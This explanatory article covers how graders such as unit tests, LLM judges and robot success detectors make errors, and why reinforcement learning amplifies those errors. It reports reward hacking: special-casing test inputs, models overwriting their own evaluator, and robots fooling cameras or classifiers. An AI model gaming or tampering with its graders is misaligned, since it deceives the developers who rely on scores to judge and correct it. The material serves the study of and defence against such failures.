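# How success detectors, unit tests and LLM judges can be exploited when their verdicts are treated as ground truth

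## What is a grader, and why can it differ from success?

A grader is any procedure that takes an attempt at a task and returns a verdict, which is either pass/fail or a score. AI developers use graders to train and evaluate their systems. Both require far more verdicts than people can give by hand, so programs and other AI models do much of the grading. Research papers also refer to graders as verifiers, checkers or reward models. The system that makes the attempts is called the policy, and it may be a language model that writes code or a controller that moves a robot arm.

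Developers want the cup to be on the shelf, the program to work, or the medical advice to be right. A grader has access only to evidence of this, such as a picture, a few outputs or a paragraph. That evidence usually matches what happened. But once someone records the grader's verdict as the ground truth, the cases where it was wrong no longer appear in the record.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses flight booking as an example. An agent (a policy that works through many steps with tools) may end by writing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads the last message and one that queries the database can return opposite verdicts on the same attempt. Whoever sets up the harness (the software that runs the attempt, calls the grader and records the score) chooses between them.

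### Pixels, outputs and text

In a simulator, a few lines of code can grade a robot because the physics engine reports exactly where every object is. Those coordinates aren't available on real hardware, so the grader has to work from images. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 graders for robots, describes how pretrained models that take in images and language have become the default there. A success detector is a learned grader that decides from camera images or video whether a robot completed its task. Success detectors differ in how much of the run they examine. SuccessVQA classifies short clips and combines the results into a verdict on the whole episode, while AutoEval, a system for testing robots unattended, applies its classifier to the state at the end. Anything that happened off camera, or before the frames the detector examines, has no effect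 on the verdict.

The usual grader for code is a unit-test grader, a set of small programs that run the submission on chosen inputs and pass it if the outputs match the expected ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects, uses this kind of grader. A fix passes if the failing tests now succeed and the tests that already succeeded still do. The verdict depends only on how the code behaves on the tested inputs.

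Essays, medical answers and research summaries have no such tests, so developers turn to an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score another system's answer. Its input is text: the question, the answer, and often a rubric, meaning a list of criteria. In the arrangement that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study, the judge gives a yes or no, *g*, for each criterion, and each criterion carries a weight, *w*. If all the weights are positive, the score is

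Σ *w*·*g* / Σ *w*,

the weighted share of criteria that the judge considers met. A judge of medical answers has the words on the page and whatever it learned in training. It doesn't have the patient.

None of these graders is best in every respect. Anthropic describes graders written as code as fast, cheap and reproducible, but liable to reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model graders can handle open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against human experts, who are slow and expensive. Wan and colleagues find a similar trade-off in robotics, where people can learn less about the task from a high score when verdicts are cheaper and more frequent.

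### A leap-year function with three tests

A program can get a perfect score from a grader and still be wrong. In an invented example, someone asks for a function that takes a year and returns whether it is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and a century year must also be divisible by 400. The grader has three tests: 2023 should return false, 2024 true and 2000 true.

Program A implements the rule and passes all three tests. Program B returns true if the year is 2000 or 2024 and false otherwise, and it also passes all three. Program B is an example of special-casing, which means writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers instead of solving the general problem. Coding agents do this in practice.

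Program C contains an honest mistake. It checks whether the year is divisible by 4 but omits the rule for century years, and it also scores three out of three.

From 2000 to 2399, program C misclassifies three years (2100, 2200 and 2300) and program B misclassifies 95. B gets the other 305 right because most years are not leap years. A fourth test on a random year from that range would expose B about one time in four, and C less than one time in a hundred. Choosing the year deliberately works better, but the two programs need different years, since 2028 exposes only B and 1900 exposes only C. Tests like these are held-out checks if the policy neither trained on them nor saw them.

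### From a wish to a claim

The three tests are one step in a process that starts with what people want, here software that handles dates properly. Someone writes a task based on that goal, someone builds a grader for the task, the grader produces a score, and someone draws a claim from the score, for instance that a model can write date functions.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) down along similar lines. In GSM8K, for example, the thing of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. A claim about reasoning therefore rests on whether numbers match. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) takes its scheme from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to quantify things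 like democracy. The scheme starts with a background concept and all its possible meanings, then moves to one chosen definition, then to an indicator, and finally to scores. An LLM judge is an indicator, and its scores are valid only if they can be read as statements about the chosen definition.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that a benchmark for agents should meet. An agent should succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and the grader should return a pass if and only if the agent succeeded. Either condition can fail. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the right result is that nothing changes. An agent that returned empty responses and knew nothing about ticketing rules therefore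 scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in the first condition and seven had flaws in the second.

Most projects use a grader to check the policy but don't check the grader itself. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Such evidence is rarer for LLM judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. Of the 679 papers that used one, only 254 compared its verdicts with human judgments. Another 179 collected both kinds of judgment but reported no comparison. In about three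 quarters of those, people and the judge scored at least one criterion in common, so a comparison would have taken little extra work.

Robotics benchmarks also report how often the policy succeeds, but Wan and colleagues note that the benchmarks report the error rate of the success check far less often. Anthropic's rule is to distrust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts, which are the full records of what the agent wrote and did.

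### Counting the errors

A grader can err in two directions. A false positive is a failed attempt that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a successful attempt that it rejects. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and somebody establishes by other means which of them really succeeded:

| | Task done | Task not done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 180 | 40 (false positives) | 220 |
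| Grader rejects | 20 (false negatives) | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate is 40 out of the 800 failures, or 5%. The false-negative rate is 20 out of the 200 successes, or 10%. The score would be 22%, close to the true 20%, because the two errors partly cancel. But 40 of the 220 accepted attempts, or 18%, are failures, so anyone who uses those attempts as examples of good work gets a much larger share of failures than the 5% false-positive rate suggests.

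Papers differ in the denominators they use for error rates. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses the denominators above, as do Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors in language-model training. Mahmoud and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge of medical answers, has a false-positive rate of 10.3% and a false-negative rate of 6.8%. These rates and the 82.9% agreement add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts. The false-positive rate would be higher as a share of the criteria that the answers really failed. For the column headings, Mahmoud and colleagues use the verdicts of three stronger models, which they describe as a better reference but still not the truth.

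False negatives can greatly lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Then a researcher found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. To guard against false negatives, Anthropic recommends giving every task a reference solution, which is a known correct solution that the grader must accept. This doesn't guard against false positives. For example, knowing that program A passes the leap-year tests doesn't show whether the tests judge program B correctly.

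### What happens to a verdict

Much of the trouble with false positives comes from reinforcement learning. In each of many rounds, the policy makes an attempt, the grader returns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to one question and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. Given programs A, B and C and a fourth that crashes, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the algorithm reinforces the first three equally. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives and is trained on.

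The survey by Wan and colleagues describes four uses of a grader's verdict, and an error has different consequences in each. If the verdict is used as a reward, the policy can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. If it is used to choose which recorded demonstrations go into training, a failure can enter the training data. If it is used to rank systems or versions of a system, the wrong version can ship. If it is used to stop or allow an action while a robot is running, sometimes within milliseconds, the hardware can break.

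Where the attempts come from matters more. When a grader filters old recordings or ranks finished systems, nobody produced the attempts to score well on it, so decent average accuracy may be enough. When the grader is a training reward, training searches for whatever scores highest, including attempts that the grader scores highly by mistake. Wan and colleagues put the run-time gate in the same class as the training reward. For both, wrong scores on one rare kind of input can make the grader unusable.

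That division is a reasonable first approximation, but a use can move from one side to the other. A filter that keeps a policy's best-scoring attempts becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning if the policy is retrained on them and the process repeats. A ranking becomes a search once developers tune their systems to place higher on it. A gate that vetoes single actions from a fixed policy is under much less optimization pressure than one that a planner can query until an action passes.

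Search doesn't find every error. Some are random, so a policy can't learn to cause them. Others have a trigger, a feature of the attempt that makes the grader accept it whether or not the task was done. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. For example, a model that can read the three tests can write Program B immediately, but a model that has never seen them would have to guess the years. Either model could write Program C, because it doesn't depend on knowing the tests.

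### Misreading, the wrong property, and tampering

Graders accept bad work for three quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Sometimes the grader misjudges the attempt, an error that a more careful grader would make less often. One of the faulty code graders that Ray built accepts printed text in place of a returned value, so a leap-year program would pass if it printed the expected words without computing anything. Graders for robot tasks have marked a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success. LLM judges often give credit when only half of a criterion is met. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found that 32.9% required two things, of which the judge accepted one as enough.

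In other cases the grader accurately checks the wrong property. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which a language model must replace every digit of a number according to a table, and the grader compares only the last pair of the result. The grader always makes that comparison correctly and never rejects a correct answer, but it gives the same reward to an answer that has mistakes before the last pair. Programs B and C pass for the same reason, since the tests correctly establish only that they give the right result for three years. Similarly, a robot can fail a task along the way and still leave every object where the final check requires it.

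A stronger grader doesn't help here, since it checks the same wrong thing more reliably. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this problem even when a strong judge supplied the reward. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. Completeness improved, while factual correctness and conciseness declined. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so the disagreement doesn't prove harm, but applying the same rubric more carefully probably wouldn't resolve it. The remedy is to change what the grader checks, by revising the rubric or adding the test for 1900.

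The remaining possibility is that the policy alters the grader or its inputs. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering, and distinguish changing the program that computes the reward from changing the information it receives. A leap-year submission that rewrites the file of expected answers changes the program, while a robot that turns the camera away changes the information. A better rubric or a sharper judge doesn't prevent tampering, because tampering depends on what the policy can reach. In their paper, last revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues judged that agents at the time mostly could not tamper seriously. By 2026, Gupta and Joshi's survey included experiments in which models learned during training to overwrite their own evaluator.

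Tampering and special-casing are both forms of reward hacking, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) separates reward hacking from unearned passes where the evidence points to a weak grader rather than deliberate exploitation. By that standard, program B is a hack and program C is a bug. The harness records three out of three for both, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

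## Why do small grader errors grow under optimisation?

The simplest way to optimise against a grader is to make many attempts and keep the ones it accepts. In the earlier table of 1,000 attempts, with a false-positive rate of 5%, 18% of the accepted attempts were failures, and that share grows as successes become rarer.

### Selection and retries

Let *s* be the policy's success rate, *t* the true-positive rate (the share of successes that the grader accepts, or one minus the false-negative rate) and *f* the false-positive rate. Of all attempts, a share *s*·*t* are successes that pass, and a share (1 − *s*)·*f* are failures that pass. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is therefore

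*s*·*t* / (*s*·*t* + (1 − *s*)·*f*).

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of successful attempts (*t*) and 5% of failed ones (*f*). If one attempt in ten succeeds, then out of 1,000 attempts the grader accepts 95 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, so 68% of what it accepts is correct. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, it accepts 9.5 successes and 49.5 failures on average, so only 16% of what it accepts is correct. Acceptance multiplies the odds of success by *t*/*f*, which is 19 here. Cutting *f* from 5% to 1% raises that factor to 95, while raising *t* from 95% to 99% raises it only to 19.8.

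Retrying doesn't help with this. Suppose a developer keeps sampling until the grader accepts an answer. On every try, the chance of accepting a correct answer is *s*·*t* and the chance of accepting a wrong one is (1 − *s*)·*f*, so the ratio between them is the same whichever try ends the search. For the policy that succeeds one time in ten, a single try yields an accepted correct answer 9.5% of the time. Ten tries raise that to 53%, but they also yield an accepted wrong answer 25% of the time. With unlimited tries, the accepted answer is correct 68% of the time and wrong 32% of the time.

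In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined the hope that weak models could match strong ones by trying often enough. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among the attempts the grader accepts, no number of retries will let the weak model catch up. They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, using the original unit tests as the grader and much larger test suites as the standard of correctness. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often, and the weakest models could not have reached GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited retries.

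Real tasks also differ in difficulty, so programs accepted on late retries are more likely to be wrong than those accepted early. Suppose a policy faces 100 tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on half of them and 1% of the time on the rest. With the grader that accepts 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, about 6% of the programs accepted in the first round are wrong. If the policy retries until every task has an accepted program, 42% are wrong, because nearly all the late acceptances come from the hard tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in HumanEval, where most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. The false-positive share rose steeply for some models and gently for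 others, and they could not explain the difference.

The ceiling comes entirely from false positives. A proof checker that never accepts a bad proof has no ceiling, and its false negatives only mean that more samples are needed. If a grader returns a score, a developer can raise the pass mark to remove some false positives, but this also removes some true ones. The highest accuracy the developer can reach then depends on how the grader behaves when *f* is close to zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that this cannot be predicted from measurements at small budgets.

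### Random errors in training

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so the success rate doesn't stay fixed. Suppose first that the grader errs at random, meaning that its chance of error depends only on whether the attempt was correct. A correct attempt then earns an average reward of *t* and a wrong one an average of *f*. With *c* = 1 for a correct attempt and *c* = 0 for a wrong one,

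expected reward = *f* + *J*·*c*, where *J* = *t* − *f*.

*J*, or Youden's index, is one minus the sum of the grader's two error rates. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0.9 for the grader above and 0 for a coin toss.

The constant *f* cancels out when training compares attempts with each other. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the group method described earlier, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The group's reward is *f* + *J*·*s* on average, so a correct answer is left with *J*·(1 − *s*) and a wrong one with −*J*·*s*. A perfect grader would give 1 − *s* and −*s*. Random errors therefore shrink the whole signal by the factor *J* without changing its direction. At a 10% success rate and *J* = 0.9, a correct answer gets +0.81 instead of +0.90, and a wrong one gets −0.09 instead of −0.10. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards,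 which rescales the signal again but can't flip its sign.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how the share of wrong answers, *p*, changes during training:

rate of change of *p* = −*η*·(*J*/*σ*)·*p*²·(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero the policy drifts, and below zero wrong answers take over. As long as *J* is positive, noise costs time and leaves the destination unchanged. With *J* = 0.5, Rad and colleagues estimate that training needs roughly twice as many steps. Their runs on Python tasks with randomly flipped verdicts also changed direction at *J* = 0.

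This reassuring result has conditions. The rate is zero when *p* = 1, so a policy that never produces a correct answer can't start learning. The equation also assumes that training runs long enough and that nothing pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

### Errors with a trigger

The more serious assumption is that the error rates stay constant while the policy changes. Two graders might both accept 95% of successes and, on the untrained policy, 5% of failures. The first accepts a random 5% of failures. The second accepts every failure that begins with a certain phrase, as 5% of the untrained policy's failures do. An audit before training would give both graders the same error rates and the same *J* of 0.9.

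With the random grader, a failure earns 0.05 on average, however the policy writes it. With the other grader, a failure that contains the phrase earns 1, which is more than the 0.95 a correct answer earns on average, so training reinforces the phrase. If every failure eventually contains it, *f* is 100% and *J* is −0.05.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) planted errors with triggers in a grader and found that neither the initial error rates nor *J* predicted how training ended. The outcome depended more on how common the trigger was at the start and whether outputs that contained it were better or worse than average by the true standard. Triggered false negatives tend to do less damage, because a policy that learns to avoid the trigger still has to answer correctly to get any reward.

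*Verifier Errors in RLVR* divides responses into correct ones, wrong ones that the grader accepts, and rejected ones. The expected reward is the sum of the first two shares, so it doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrongly accepted ones. A policy with 30% correct answers and 5% wrongly accepted ones gets an expected reward of 0.35. If training moves those shares to 25% and 20%, the reward rises to 0.45 even though the policy has become worse.

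### Which outcomes grow

Many graders return graded scores, and many training methods penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. For that combination there is an exact formula for the best policy. Write π₀ for the original policy, π for the new one and *r*(*x*) for the score of attempt *x*. Training tries to maximise

average score under π − β·KL(π‖π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's attempts. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets the penalty on this divergence, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation.

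To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

π\*(*x*) = π₀(*x*)·e^(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of π₀(*x*)·e^(*r*(*x*)/β) over all attempts and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*x*) = β·log(π\*(*x*)/π₀(*x*)) + β·log *Z*. Substituting this for the score in the objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

β·log *Z* − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. So the best policy is π\*, the original policy with the probability of each attempt multiplied by e^(*r*/β) and then rescaled. This is called the exponential tilt. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took it from earlier work on language models and used it to predict which failures of a robot policy would grow.

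If all attempts with a given outcome get the same score *r*, the logarithm of that outcome's share is its starting value plus *r*/β minus log *Z*. As 1/β increases, log *Z* grows at a rate equal to the policy's current average score, so an outcome becomes more common as long as its score is above that average. When scores vary within an outcome, it becomes more common at the start of optimisation if its mean score is above the policy's average, and its highest scores matter more as optimisation gets stronger.

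Correctness doesn't appear anywhere in this rule. A failure can grow without outscoring success, provided that it outscores the attempts it replaces.

Suppose a policy succeeds on 20% of its attempts, produces failures that look like successes on 10%, and fails plainly on the other 70%. The grader scores these outcomes 0.65, 0.60 and 0.20, so it ranks them correctly. Optimising with β = 0.2 multiplies each outcome's share by e^(score/β), which gives weights of 0.2·e^3.25 = 5.16, 0.1·e^3 = 2.01 and 0.7·e^1 = 1.90. Dividing by their sum gives 57% successes, 22% lookalike failures and 21% plain failures. The success rate has nearly tripled, and the rate of lookalike failures has more than doubled.

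A grader that makes a slightly worse mistake might score the lookalike 0.70. The table shows the shares of successes and lookalikes for both scores, and the rest are plain failures.

| | Success, lookalike at 0.60 | Lookalike at 0.60 | Success, lookalike at 0.70 | Lookalike at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| β = 0.2 | 57% | 22% | 50% | 32% |
| β = 0.05 | 84% | 16% | 42% | 58% |
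| β = 0.02 | 96% | 4% | 14% | 86% |

When the lookalike scores 0.60, its share rises and then falls, because the average score eventually passes 0.60. When the lookalike scores 0.70, success peaks at about 54% near β = 0.12, where the average score reaches 0.65. Success then falls below its starting level, while the average score rises throughout, from 0.34 to 0.58, 0.68 and 0.69. Someone who stopped at β = 0.2 would see a large improvement in either case.

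Whether the lookalike's share grows also depends on which attempts it competes with. Suppose the plain failures happen because the object is out of reach, which training can't change. The lookalike then competes only with success, and its score of 0.60 is below success's 0.65. With β = 0.2, its share falls from 10% to about 8%, although the scores are the same as before. Luo and colleagues state the rule this way, comparing an outcome's mean score with that of the attempts it competes with. The rule matched their test on a robot that had to open a particular drawer, where successes and wrong-drawer openings increased together.

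The tilt also shows that random errors can lower the final accuracy as well as delay it. With random errors, a correct attempt's expected score is *J* higher than a wrong one's, so training multiplies the odds of success by e^(*J*/β). Starting from one success in ten with β = 0.2, the policy reaches 94% success with a perfect grader, 91% with *J* = 0.9, and only 58% with *J* = 0.5. Gupta and Joshi make a similar point about Rad and colleagues' equations: with a KL penalty, training settles at a level that depends on *J*, and longer training does not necessarily close the gap.

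### Is any imperfect reward safe to optimise?

The lookalike at 0.70 is dangerous because the grader ranks a failure above a success. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is possible to design a simplified reward that never misranks anything. Their definition compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains policies A and B such that A has the higher average true reward and B has the higher average proxy reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable.

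"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot's choice to clean each room is all-or-nothing.

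The result depends heavily on that last condition. If the robot can act randomly, one policy might always clean the kitchen and clean the attic 90% of the time, while another cleans only the attic. The first has a higher true reward (1.9 versus 1) but a lower proxy reward (0.9 versus 1), so the pair of reward functions is now hackable.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same value or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on flat, parallel surfaces. If the surfaces for the two rewards are at different angles, any region with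 volume contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem, since the set of such policies also contains an open region.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, meaning one that distinguishes some policies without copying the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also proves a similar impossibility result for learned simulators, where there is no such guarantee even for a finite set of policies.

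In these theorems, "hackable" means only that a misranked pair of policies exists, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach it. For example, a policy in which a dishwashing robot solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would count as misranked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorems still rule out a general argument that a proxy is safe because it is simple or nearly right.

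*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learned reward with low average prediction error can still lead to high regret, which is the gap between the true reward of the resulting policy and the best attainable. Luo and colleagues cite this result to explain why accuracy tests miss failures that training then amplifies. The tilt shows how this could happen. If the example with the lookalike at 0.60 also includes a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts and that the grader scores 1.0, that failure adds at most 0.0001 to the average error, and a check of 500 attempts has a 95% chance of not including it. At β = 0.2 the failure still makes up only 0.2% of attempts, but at β = 0.05 it makes up 32%, and at β = 0.02 nearly all of them.

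### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for this, so they used one large reward model, a network trained to predict which answer people prefer, as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

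The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score generally kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: *d*·(*a* − *b*·*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*·(*a* − *b*·log *d*).

Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants *a* and *b* differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *a*/*b*, while the reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b* and could be optimised further before the curve peaked.

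Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from, where the patterns it learned no longer hold. A proxy that had learned that longer answers are better, for instance, would go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping. Unlike such a trigger, random noise can't make the true score peak and then fall if the noise is independent of the true score and both are normally distributed. When the proxy score is the sum of the two, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for lucky noise. If they have equal variance, only half of every point gained is real, so the proxy overstates the progress, but the true score still rises.

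A KL penalty did not fix this in their experiments. It made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, but the gold score was no better at a given distance from the original policy. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. The gold model was also only another reward model, and the policies were GPT-3 models that could not deliberately manipulate a grader. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) nevertheless found the same curve shape in methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

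### Where the theory stops

Existing theory covers random errors under GRPO, and a formula gives the best policy when the scores are known and training includes a KL penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest gap in the field is that nobody has a full account of exploitable errors in training that compares answers within a group.

The tilt doesn't fill this gap because it only reweights attempts that the original policy already makes, while full fine-tuning, as Luo and colleagues point out, also creates new behaviour. The tilt also preserves the original ratio between two outcomes with equal scores, but in Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO without a penalty, the answer that was most common at the start displaces the others with equal reward. Those equations don't favour correct answers over a wrong answer that the grader always accepts.

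*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that within a single group of *K* answers, no answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation) can exceed (*K* − 1)/√*K*. For eight answers the limit is about 2.5, and an answer reaches it when it is the only one the grader accepts. If the grader accepts four of the eight, each of those gets only about 0.9. So training reinforces a false positive most strongly on the hardest questions, where every honest attempt fails. If the grader accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question, even if all eight answers are wrong.

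## How do robots fool learned success detectors?

A learned success detector is trained to score outcomes from a set of images, so its errors depend on which images are in that set. A robot can create situations that appear in none of them.

### From images to a reward

Suppose a robot arm has to push a green block onto a red marker. Someone photographs the table with the block on the marker and labels these images 1, then photographs it with the block elsewhere and labels those 0. A neural network takes an image *s* and outputs a number *p*(*s*) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to lower its average loss over the images. The loss is −log *p*(*s*) for an image labelled 1 and −log(1 − *p*(*s*)) for an image labelled 0, so an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the image shows a success and 2.30 if it shows a failure. The trained network is a classifier whose output serves as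 an estimate of the probability that an image shows a success.

The estimate then becomes a reward. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, describe a software package for training physical robots that uses the logarithm,

*r*(*s*) = log *p*(success | *s*).

After the robot moves, the camera takes a picture, and the natural logarithm of the classifier's output for that picture serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, so nobody has to measure where the block is. The reward is 0 when the output is 1, about −0.7 when it is 0.5 and about −4.6 when it is 0.01.

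The loss constrains the network only on the training images. Suppose the red marker is visible in every labelled failure and hidden under the block in every labelled success. The rule "no red visible" then separates the two sets perfectly, and it would also pass a test on more photographs of the same kind. But an arm can also satisfy this rule by resting its gripper on the marker, which is far easier than pushing the block onto it. An untrained arm will occasionally cover the marker by accident, get a much higher reward than for anything else it does, and learn to do it more often. Training therefore moves the policy away from the kind of images the classifier was trained on and towards images it wrongly gives high scores.

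Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, shows this on the same pushing task. The classifier's output reaches 1.0 even though the green object is not on the marker. Singh attributes this to the arm moving in a peculiar way that the negative examples did not include, but he doesn't identify which image feature raised the score. To rule out such cases in advance, the negative examples would have to cover everything the robot could do in front of the camera.

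A well-known failure from 2017 looks similar but came from mistaken human labels. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies from human comparisons. A person picked the better of two short clips, a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the policy trained on the model's predictions. In one simulated task, an arm that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This fooled the people comparing the clips, and more labels from the same camera would not have helped. As a remedy, OpenAI added thick lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. In Singh's case, by contrast, a person could have labelled the image correctly, and the classifier lacked only that example.

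### Negative examples from the policy's own attempts

If nobody can list the negative examples in advance, the policy can supply them. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method called VICE, in which the user provides only examples of success. VICE alternates between training the policy against the current classifier and updating the classifier, each time adding all the states the policy visited to the classifier's training set as negative examples.

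Labelling everything the policy does as a failure sounds wrong, because some of it will be success. It works because the user's examples pull the other way. Let *g*(*s*) be how common an image is among the user's examples and *v*(*s*) how common it is among the policy's own. If training uses equal numbers of each, the classifier with the lowest loss outputs

*p*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) / (*g*(*s*) + *v*(*s*)).

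A gripper resting on the marker never occurs in the user's examples, so *g* is zero there, and the output falls towards zero once the policy has used the trick. A real success occurs in both sets and keeps a higher output. If the policy comes to produce exactly the images the user supplied, the output is 0.5 everywhere and every image gets the same reward. The output also no longer estimates the probability of success, since a perfect attempt can score 0.5.

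The classifier learns about a trick only after the policy has discovered it, so each new trick adds training time. A real success that looks unlike any of the user's examples also has *g* near zero, so the method penalizes it. The user therefore has to supply varied examples, and Fu and colleagues needed between 500 and 10,000 success states, depending on the task. In their comparison, a classifier trained once in advance failed on two of three tasks.

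*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), the paper behind Singh's post, cut the number of examples a person must provide from thousands to about 80 by having a person also label images during training. From time to time, the software uses the classifier's outputs to pick an image from the robot's recent experience, and a person answers whether it shows a success. Putting a mug on a coaster took 25 answers and slightly more than an hour of robot time. Sliding a book into a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took fewer than 75 answers and less than four hours. An ordinary classifier with fixed negative examples had a 0% success rate on all three tasks.

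A few dozen human answers about images the policy had produced were enough to turn failure into success. But a person still has to be present during training, and can judge only what the image shows. If the arm hid the gap between its hand and the object, a person would give the wrong answer here too, as happened in 2017.

### How accurate are detectors in practice?

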